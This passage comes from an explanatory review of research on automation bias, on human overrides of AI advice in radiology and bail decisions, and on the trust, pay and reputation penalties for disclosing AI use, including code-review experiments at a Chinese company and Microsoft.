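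*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The last two columns of the table cover scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
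|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both experiments, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The mammography experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from losing good advice. The aneurysm experiment compared a false AI finding with no AI, which isolates the harm better, but it had only 30 readings per group.

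Wrong suggestions can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked the image as clear. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who has barely looked at a tumour is unlikely to override the AI correctly, even if she is generally sceptical of it.

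Warnings may not stop clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays did so even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Why the same reviewer can make both errors

Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. A reviewer wrongly overrides 9 of those 90 and accepts 5 of the 10 wrong ones. She makes 14 errors, 9 from trusting the AI too little and 5 from trusting it too much. That is four more than if she had followed it every time. If she trusted it less in every case, she would accept fewer of its wrong diagnoses but override more of its right ones.

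The radiology model produces both errors with fixed weights. A weight of 0.26 on the AI's assessment moves the radiologist too little when the AI has detected something she missed, but it can move her too far when the assessment mostly reflects what she has already seen.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Consistent with this, the imaging review mentions a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A reviewer could therefore override good advice when she feels sure of herself and accept bad advice when she doesn't.

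Study design may also explain why the two kinds of study find different errors. An experiment that plants many wrong suggestions gives clinicians many chances to follow bad advice. A comparison between judges and an algorithm that outperforms most of them is more likely to reveal harmful overrides. Neither approach shows how common each error is in ordinary practice.

### Trials with newer models

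CheXpert dates from 2019, the bail algorithm was a points system introduced in 2016, and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used no real AI. Clinicians now use language models that can discuss a whole case, and researchers have begun to publish trials of them.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access left much of the model's ability unused, but it's unclear from the scores why. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked the model unhelpful questions.

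Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a 2026 trial of an assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is talking to the patient. It cites a second trial of the language model GPT-4 that found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and it discusses signs of overreliance in its own results.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports a study in which physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's answer. When the answer was misleading, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, even when they were shown the model's reasoning. The physicians also tended to rate the misleading answers neutrally or negatively, so a low opinion of an answer did not reliably keep them from being misled by it. The size of the effect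 is very uncertain.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* is a 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists were given risk estimates for breast images. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases. More experienced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were about as accurate whether the estimate was right or wrong.

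These trials give clearer evidence that clinicians follow language models' wrong answers than that they reject correct ones. To learn whether overrides help, researchers would need to count how often the clinician was right when the clinician and the model disagreed. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, overriding improves accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of those cases. As models improve, clinicians will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements unless they also become more selective about when to override.

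### Whether distrust explains the harmful overrides

Agarwal's radiologists mostly had a good opinion of the AI, even though harmful overrides are often taken as a sign of distrust like that in the forecasting experiments, where people had seen a model err. At the end of the study, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Treating its prediction as independent evidence doesn't show distrust either, since this gives the prediction too much weight.

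One alternative explanation is that a judge overrides a score because she knows something the algorithm doesn't, which is in principle a good reason. The radiologists' own assessments did contain useful information beyond the AI's prediction. To test this explanation in the bail data, Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated each group of judges using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the models imitating them, so their extra information was helping, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges may have sincerely believed that they knew something important but been wrong about what it meant.

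Legal liability and public blame could also drive overrides. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might raise her estimate when the AI predicts disease but refuse to lower it when the AI predicts health. Agarwal and colleagues rule out this one-way pattern, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent. But they were reading old cases with no patient at risk, so the experiment shows that the errors occur without liability but provides little evidence about how liability affects real practice.

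Blame seems to matter more in court. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges can share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm when they follow its recommendation. Fear of blame might explain why a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing. But it doesn't explain well why a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, since that exposes the judge to more blame. Such releases were nearly half of all overrides in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues.

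Judges' behavior before elections is further evidence that overrides depend on incentives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges probably did not start trusting the algorithm before the election and stop soon after it, so a judge's override rate is a poor measure of trust.

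Overconfidence is harder to separate from distrust of the AI. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and her own reading a weight of 0.88 may be underrating the AI or overrating herself. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI, which suggests overconfidence. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) also lists overconfidence among the leading explanations for underuse, and adds another explanation, that workers rely on AI less when an evaluator can see them doing so.

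A direct test of whether professionals discount advice because it comes from AI would give them all identical advice and tell half of them that it came from a human colleague. If both groups discounted it equally, the AI label would not be the cause. Logg and colleagues ran a comparison like this with national-security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either source. The radiology, bail and hiring studies had no such comparison, so they can show that overrides did harm, but not that people would have given a colleague's advice more weight.

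## Trust, pay and perceived accuracy when AI use is disclosed

Unlike the radiology and bail studies, most experiments on AI-use disclosure vary only the AI label. But many measure what people think of the person who did the work rather than the work itself.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in all of them people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. More than 5,000 participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. According to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article the two researchers wrote for the business school EGADE, the tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. The participants included students, legal analysts and hiring managers.

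*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the AI's role was described as only proofreading, or when the disclosure included that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trust fell whether or not the audience already knew about the AI.

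Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. That extra drop is easier to defend, because someone caught keeping quiet about AI has given people a reason to doubt their candour as well as their methods.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) notes Schilke and Reimann's argument that people trust a human who discloses AI help even less than an AI agent doing the same task alone. They reason that shared authorship leaves it unclear who is in charge of the work. A general dislike of algorithms therefore doesn't seem to explain the penalty for disclosure.

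Their main explanation is *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a human to do the thinking in a human's job, so disclosing AI use draws attention to a broken norm. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation. Schilke and Reimann then split legitimacy, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), into typicality (whether people normally do the job this way), commitment (whether the person cares about doing it well) and authenticity (whether the result reflects the person's own sincere judgment).

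In one study, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a difference of 15% or 0.46 standard deviations. They also rated him as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The ratings were consistent with the explanation that an unusual practice makes people doubt the director's commitment and authenticity, and that these doubts lower trust.

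Schilke and Reimann showed that disclosure lowered each of the three perceptions, but they did not manipulate the perceptions, so the experiment does not establish that one caused the next. A dismissal letter is also an unusual example of work, since an employee could be appalled that the boss used ChatGPT to fire someone without suspecting any errors in the letter.

People do mention worries about quality when they explain their reactions. The researchers also asked 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and 76 had concerns. Some called her lazy or said she was taking the easy route, but others expected the tool to make mistakes or screen out good applicants. A reader cannot tell these complaints apart from a lower trust score alone.

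### Competence, laziness and professional reputation

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants correctly expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, the Fuqua School of Business' summary of the research, reports that observers judged AI users to be lazier, less diligent and less competent than people who had asked a colleague for help or used other software. Job candidates who used AI also seemed a worse fit and had poorer hiring prospects.

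The penalty was smaller when AI clearly suited the task, which suggests that observers were partly thinking about the likely results and not only objecting to AI. It disappeared when the evaluators often used AI themselves.

That last result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's. In their data, a favourable attitude to technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced the penalty without removing it, but frequent AI use made no difference. Other evidence tends to support Reif and colleagues. For example, the 2026 code-review study found no penalty among people for whom AI use was normal. But an experiment on family doctors shows that familiarity with AI does not always remove the penalty.

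In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 Americans advertisements for fictitious doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, and others said the doctor never did. Participants rated the AI-using doctors as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty was larger among people under 45, who are probably more used to AI, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

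Participants were also more inclined to seek a second opinion when the doctor used AI, and less inclined to follow the treatment plan. A second opinion adds a check that might catch a wrong diagnosis, but ignoring a sound treatment plan is a false rejection. The experiment can't show which would happen more often, because the doctors were fictional and made no diagnoses. It may also overstate the penalty for using AI, since the comparison was with doctors who advertised that they never used it, and some participants may have favored those doctors because of that promise.

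An established reputation does not seem to protect people when their AI use is disclosed. In a 2026 experiment described in FIU News' *AI may boost productivity but it can hurt a creator's reputation*, participants heard the same piece of music, credited either to the film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year student. Telling them that the credited composer had collaborated with AI lowered the reputation and perceived competence of both Zimmer and the student.

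People can think less of a creator for using AI without thinking less of the work. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire reports three experiments and a field survey comparing creators who worked with AI with those who worked with another human. Ratings of the creative work did not reliably differ, but people judged the creators who used AI more negatively and thought they had put in less effort.

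### Paying to punish AI users, and paying them less

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to punish others for using AI. First, 143 people in the United Kingdom counted emojis in five picture grids, earning 20 pence for each correct answer. All but four could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right.

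Another 491 people then received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to reduce the first group's bonuses. Each penny spent took five pence off a £1 bonus, and nobody received the money taken. The second group made decisions about people who had used the model on anywhere from none to all five of the grids. In some cases the experimenters had observed how often the person used the model, and in others the person had reported it. One randomly chosen decision took effect.

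| Grids solved with the model | Bonus destroyed, observed use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Deciders destroyed about 10% of the worker's bonus even when the worker had no access to the model, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. When the worker relied on the model for every grid, deciders destroyed an average of 36%, at a cost to themselves of about seven pence. The median was 20%, so a minority of severe punishers raised the average. Deciders who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as the worker's AI use rose.

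People who said they had not used the model lost slightly more than people the experimenters had observed not using it. Niszczota and Grützner take this as a sign that deciders suspected the first group of lying. But the gap is under two percentage points, and neither group lost significantly more than people with no access to the model. Deciders also saw these denials alongside other people's admissions, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

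Deciders seem to have objected to bonuses that people had not worked for. They rated heavier AI users as lazier, and those who saw more laziness destroyed more money. Fear of defects cannot explain the punishment, because every person whose bonus was at stake had solved all five grids correctly. But counting emojis has little purpose beyond the effort itself, and people may be more forgiving when they need the result.

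Employers care about results, but they still pay less when workers use AI. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In the first, people imagined hiring a graphic designer for an advertisement that would take about an hour. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer had asked to use AI. In another, participants read that their employees had become slightly more productive. With no explanation for the gain, 79% would raise pay, compared with 52% when new AI tools were the main reason.

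Two of the studies used real money. The researchers paid people to write social-media posts for a fictional coffee maker and picked four posts of similar length and quality. In one study, 505 participants acting as managers each read one post and chose a bonus of up to $5, knowing that their choice would help determine how much the writer received. A random half were told that the writer had used AI, whether or not it was true. They gave an average bonus of $2.28, which was 30% lower than the $3.27 average in the other half. In the other study, managers divided $1 among all four writers and gave the two labelled as AI users a total of 35 cents.

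Because the labels were random, differences between the posts cannot explain the gap. Kim and colleagues argue that people pay less because they give AI-assisted workers less credit. In two further studies, participants thought that an AI-assisted designer deserved less credit, and this belief statistically accounted for much of the lower pay. When an employment contract set the usual bonus, the part of the gap linked to credit shrank from about $27 to $17, although the estimate of that change was imprecise.

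Participants offered $48.60 to a designer who worked alone, $35.30 to one who used AI and $53.60 to one who worked with another designer, so they did not penalise all help. The comparison is imperfect because the second designer would presumably expect to be paid too.

A client may offer less for AI-assisted work without misjudging its quality. If she thought she was buying an hour of skilled labour, she may reasonably expect a discount when software does half of it. Her offer doesn't show whether she also made the mistake of thinking the finished advertisement was worse.

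### Labels on true and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. People had written half of each kind, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the same news stories. Depending on the group, the AI label appeared on all the AI headlines, some of them, no headlines, or a mixture of AI and human headlines. Participants rated either the accuracy of the headlines or their own willingness to share them.

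When the researchers labelled all the AI headlines, perceived accuracy fell by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. People who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it raised people's threshold for judging a headline accurate but barely changed how well they told true headlines from false ones.

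Without labels, people rated the AI headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the writing itself had not made them suspicious. When the researchers put the AI label on headlines written by people, ratings of those headlines fell too.

In the experiment, AI headlines were true as often as human ones, so the AI label was no guide to accuracy. Participants could not have known this, and a reader might reasonably suspect that AI headlines are less reliable elsewhere. Still, participants did not treat the label as proof that a headline was false. Across ratings of accuracy and willingness to share, the AI label had an effect of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying that a headline was false. The "false" label appeared only on false headlines, so it widened the gap in ratings between true and false ones.

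The second experiment tested what people thought the AI label meant. One group read that it meant AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, and another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label did not significantly lower ratings in either group. It did lower ratings among participants who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much among those who read no definition. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means nobody supervised the work.

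A fuller description removed the discount on headlines, while Schilke and Reimann's softer wordings did not restore trust in people. One reason may be that a journalist's involvement can reassure a reader deciding whether a headline is true, whereas someone deciding what sort of worker a colleague is may hold any AI use against them. Altay and Gilardi also quizzed participants on the definition and then repeated it, which gave participants more chance to absorb it than someone reading an ordinary disclosure would have.

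Not every experiment on other content found a discount. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found no distrust of text disclosed as AI-generated. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a 2026 review, found that labels mostly either didn't affect the credibility of news stories or affected it only under certain conditions. Findings on trust in the journalist or outlet conflicted more often. McGuire's participants similarly gave lower ratings to the creators but not to their work.

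The size of the effect can also depend on what researchers measure and what participants compare. In a 2022 study, an AI label lowered trust in news by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the news was true, according to a co-author's account on the UVA Darden website. Altay and Gilardi put the same study's effect on perceived accuracy much lower, at 1.9 points when participants saw one kind of label and 3.6 when they saw human and AI labels together. Seeing human and AI items together also affected the results of the Airbnb experiment.

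### Literary style judged by people and by AI

Judgments of literary style have no objectively correct answer, but researchers can compare those made with and without authorship labels. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 translated passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write the same story in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched a given style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices for GPT-4's passage.

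| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages until they learned who had written them. Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled as human-written, and AI models' choices by 34.3 points. GPT-4's passages gained support under the false labels. They would have lost support if the labels had prompted closer reading that exposed real weaknesses in them.

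Queneau's fame may explain part of the human result, because the label on his passages named him. The bias was about as large with plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" labels, but the researchers tested those only on AI models.

An organisation that screens with a language model to avoid human prejudice could therefore end up with a stronger form of that prejudice. The effect may depend on the task and on how much of the work AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, found no discount when AI had only assisted the authors, but every reviewer gave lower ratings when AI had done all the work.

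### Whether less effort justifies less trust

People who mark down an AI user may be making a reasonable inference about the person. Schilke and Reimann point out that effort takes time and energy, so someone who puts it in shows that they care about the result. Someone who wrote a whole report has read every line, but someone who generated it may not have. If a manager can check only a tenth of the report, how much care the author probably took is good evidence about the quality of the rest.

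This reasoning is strongest when the judgment is about future work. In the warehouse experiment, one trust question was whether participants would give the director a critical task they could not monitor. They could not settle that by reading his letter closely, however well written it was, so information about how he works remains relevant.

But effort does not explain all of the results. Trust fell even for proofreading with AI, which saves very little effort. Asking a colleague for help can save a lot of effort, yet Reif et al.'s participants judged it less harshly than using AI. A person might also spend the time AI saves on checking facts, in which case it would be wrong to infer carelessness from their AI use.

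The inference also depends on what people assume about those who don't mention using AI. Most of these experiments compare someone who discloses AI use with someone who says nothing about it, but outside the laboratory many people who say nothing have used AI too. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) cites a survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work.

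Suppose that 50 of 100 workers use AI, that using it raises the defect rate from 10% to 20%, and that only 10 of the 50 users disclose it. The 90 silent workers include 40 AI users, so their average defect rate is:

(40 × 20% + 50 × 10%) / 90 = 14.4%

Work from someone who discloses AI use is then 5.6 percentage points riskier than work from someone who doesn't, not 10. If people who disclose are also more careful than average, the difference is even smaller. A manager who assumes that people who don't disclose AI use never use it will discount disclosed work too much.

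A manager who knows the worker should need to rely less on such averages. Most of the experiments on people used *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented situations, which gave participants little information beyond the AI use. But better information about the worker may not remove the penalty. When Kim and colleagues described a designer who had worked with the participant for four years, the offer still fell from $53 to $40 if the designer used AI.

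For finished work, the effect of lower trust on quality depends on what the reviewer does next. A manager who trusts an author less might recalculate the figures in a report and find an error, or might stop reading after the first page. None of the experiments on trust and pay counted the errors reviewers caught, so they can't show which is more likely.

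## Identical code rated at two technology companies

A programmer who reviews a colleague's code also judges the colleague, and an AI label could change either judgment. Two large experiments asked professional engineers to rate both the code and its author. Engineers at a Chinese technology company rated authors who had used AI lower than other authors, while engineers at Microsoft rated the two groups about the same.

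### Lower ratings for the author, not the code

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same short piece of Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. The researchers varied only whether that engineer was said to have used AI and whether the engineer was said to be a man or a woman. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the average competence rating on an 11-point scale was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. That is a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations.

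The code's average quality score was 7.02 in one group and 6.90 in the other, which is not a statistically significant difference. The reported p-value of 0.265 implies that any drop was probably smaller than a third of a point, about half the drop in competence ratings.

Some press reports presented ratings of the engineer's competence as ratings of the code. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, wrote that reviewers rated the AI-labelled code 9% worse, and Tech Monitor wrote that men who did not use AI judged women's AI-assisted code 26% more harshly. A manager who read either report might worry that reviewers were rejecting good code. The experiment suggests instead that engineers may lose standing for work that reviewers consider just as good.

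Part of that loss could be reasonable, since someone who thinks AI did most of the work has some reason to treat the code as weaker evidence of the author's skill. But that doesn't explain why reviewers credited men who used AI with 40% of the work and women who used it with 35% for the same code. The gender gap in competence ratings also remained after the researchers adjusted for credit.

The AI label lowered women's competence ratings by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41. Combined with the overall averages, these figures imply that a man who used AI scored about 6.6, the same as a woman who had not, and that a woman who used AI scored about 5.8.

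The evidence that women face a larger penalty is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. Women's competence ratings dropped 0.42 points more than men's, but that difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Men's ratings probably fell too, since their drop is about 2.4 times its standard error, although Gai said in an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men who used AI kept the same competence rating. Acar and colleagues also say that the penalty was worse for older workers, but the experiment Çıtak describes did not vary the code author's age. The age differences Çıtak describes are in who used the company's AI tool and who expected their manager to think less of them for using it.

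Fortune (2026) described a résumé experiment that found a similar gender gap. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question the candidate's trustworthiness when the same AI-assisted résumé had the name Emily Clarke rather than James Clarke. Both groups knew about the AI, so the gap could reflect a general bias against women rather than a harsher response to their AI use.

Reviewers' own use of AI made a bigger difference. Engineers who had not adopted AI rated authors 0.90 points lower for using it, or 0.46 standard deviations. Among engineers who had adopted it, the penalty was only 0.02 standard deviations. Men who had not adopted AI gave the largest penalty, 1.79 points, when rating women who had used it, though that estimate rests on a small part of the sample.

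The company had installed an AI coding assistant on every work computer and promoted it throughout 2024, but only 41% of its 28,698 engineers had tried it by the end of the year. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager used AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Fear of being judged may have put people off, but people who disliked the tool may also have expected their managers to dislike it. Most respondents expected little penalty. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that using AI would hurt their manager's opinion of them was below 2.

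### A junior title mattered at Microsoft

For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. Each piece had an invented author, either a Level 1 Engineer (the most junior grade) or a Principal Engineer. The message describing the code ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". Every reviewer saw all four combinations of job title and AI statement, randomly matched to the four pieces of code.

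The AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). On the same scale, the penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28, well outside that interval. The label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, perceptions of the author as lazy, willingness to recommend hiring the author, or the number of comments reviewers left.

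The author's job title did affect ratings. Reviewers rated principal engineers 0.18 standard deviations higher than junior engineers for competence, and rated their code 0.15 standard deviations higher. They considered the junior engineers' code less readable and less secure, although the code was identical. The effect did not differ detectably between senior and junior reviewers. Job title had no detectable effect on hiring recommendations or the number of comments.

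A job title can be useful evidence when a reviewer can't inspect something well, as is often the case with security flaws. A reviewer who has just read the code has less need of that evidence to judge its readability. The Microsoft engineers therefore weren't judging the code purely on its contents, even though they seem to have ignored whether AI had helped write it.

Bias of this kind may matter in real reviews. Butler and colleagues compare their result with an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineors had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior ones. They estimate that bias about identical code could account for roughly a third of that difference, but they call this an order-of-magnitude estimate because pushback is not the same as a competence rating. In an earlier experiment, an author's seniority did not affect university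 students' ratings of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals pay more attention to rank because they work in a hierarchy.

The experiment does not show whether either label affected review quality. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the published results give the number of comments, not how many of those bugs the reviewers found.

### Why the results might differ

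The two experiments differed in several ways besides the reviewers' familiarity with AI.

| | Chinese company | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,026 | 447 |
| Pieces of code per reviewer | 1 | 4 |
| AI use | 41% of the company's engineers had tried its coding tool | 97.8% of reviewers used AI to write code |
| Effect of AI label on author's competence | −0.31 standard deviations | −0.03 standard deviations |
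| Effect of AI label on rating of code | No significant change | No significant change |

Familiarity fits the numbers well. Suppose that Microsoft's AI users and non-users had penalised authors as much as the same groups at the Chinese company. The average penalty at Microsoft would then have been:

(97.8% × 0.02) + (2.2% × 0.46) = 0.03 standard deviations

That is almost exactly what Butler and colleagues found. Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment also supports this explanation: eWeek reports that managers who used AI viewed AI users less negatively. But only about ten of the Microsoft reviewers never used AI to write code, too few to show whether non-users there would have penalised its use.

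Another possibility is that many Microsoft reviewers missed the label. It was one sentence in the message describing the code, with no icon or highlighting, while the author's title stayed at the top of the screen beside a name and photo. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant noticed the label. AI came up in 28 of 238 written comments when the label said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not. Some reviewers clearly noticed the label, but how many is unknown.

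Inattention could have hidden a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company only if it was common. If people who noticed the label lowered their ratings by 0.28 standard deviations and everyone else ignored it, the average penalty would fall within the confidence interval only if reviewers noticed the label in fewer than about 46% of reviews (0.130 ÷ 0.28). That is possible, since participants asked for the author's level gave the assigned title in only 48.1% of reviews. But Butler and colleagues think many of them were giving their own estimate of the author's skill, as one person had done in a pilot test. The title did affect ratings, so at least some reviewers noticed it.

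The engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, which could have influenced the result in either direction. Seeing AI and non-AI labels side by side can draw attention to the difference, as it did in the experiments on news and Airbnb profiles. It can also reveal what the researchers are testing, so participants may try to look fair. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and the engineers had to email their results to the study's coordinator, so some may have been reluctant to mark colleagues down for using AI, although the engineers still marked down junior authors.

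National culture could also matter, but with only one company from each country, its effect can't be separated from that of other differences between the companies. The Chinese company had heavily promoted its AI tool, so management's encouragement was not enough to prevent a penalty there.

The passage of time alone is a weak explanation. Microsoft's engineers took part in October and November 2025, after another year of rapid growth in AI use. But in March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian ran an experiment with 961 American office workers and found that they still labelled AI users lazy. Those participants judged an email rather than code, and Atlassian has a commercial interest in workplace AI, but the result suggests the stigma had not disappeared by then.

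### Assistance and authorship

Both experiments described the AI as helping a human author, so the difference between AI-assisted and AI-generated work does not obviously explain the conflicting results. But reviewers may have imagined different amounts of help. At the Chinese company, reviewers credited the human author with less than half the work. Microsoft's engineers use these tools often and may have pictured a person directing and checking the AI, but Butler and colleagues did not ask them what they pictured.

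The distinction matters more when the Microsoft result is compared with other research on code. Rahman and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named the author as a machine, in this case an automated repair tool that predated modern language models. The lower trust they found in their own survey also concerned code produced substantially by AI.

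In a more recent experiment, the label affected which code some people chose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI had written every fix, and all of them passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and some said the label was the reason, but most ignored it. A slight preference for human work can decide a choice between two fixes that look equally good, even if it would hardly change a rating.

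The models in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* also penalised AI authorship but not AI assistance. Naming an AI as a paper's author lowered ratings by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before giving its rating.

People, however, do not always rate code lower when it is attributed to AI. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* attributed revisions to either a human or AI and found no such penalty. The Microsoft result may therefore apply to some AI-generated code, but assuming so would be risky for a change that an AI agent had written with little supervision.

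### Whether the penalty fades as AI use becomes normal

The Microsoft experiment shows that professional reviewers do not always penalise AI use. The most likely reason is that nearly all the reviewers in the experiment used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to persist as AI spreads, but most of their participants did not work somewhere like Microsoft, where people used AI routinely and felt comfortable telling managers and colleagues.

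Neither experiment shows that using AI makes a person more tolerant of it. Engineers at the Chinese company chose whether to use the tool, and people who already respected AI users may have been more willing to try it. The penalty could therefore look smaller among users even if using the tool changed nobody's judgement. In Almog's study, workers who had just used AI on a task, and been judged for it, still penalised reliance on AI when they evaluated others, which is a reason to doubt that a little experience is enough.

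A culture that accepts AI use might also matter more than personal experience, though the two occurred together at Microsoft. An engineer who used AI every day but whose colleagues disapproved of it might still think less of others who admitted using it, or keep quiet about their own use.

A better test would recruit engineers who do not use AI, give a random half of them several months of regular practice with it, and then ask everyone to rate identical code with and without an AI label. A smaller penalty in the group that practised would show that using AI changes judgments. Running the test in several companies with different attitudes to AI would help separate the effect of personal use from that of workplace culture. The label should be prominent, and the researchers should check that participants noticed it. They should also publish their analysis plan in advance, as the team at the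 Chinese company did but Butler and colleagues did not.

The Microsoft experiment could have missed a penalty that applied only to women, because its invented authors had gender-neutral names and pictures. If the penalties for women and men differ by as much as the Chinese company's figures suggest, researchers would need a larger experiment, with about 2,800 engineers each rating one piece of code, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

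## How developers inspect code labelled as AI-generated

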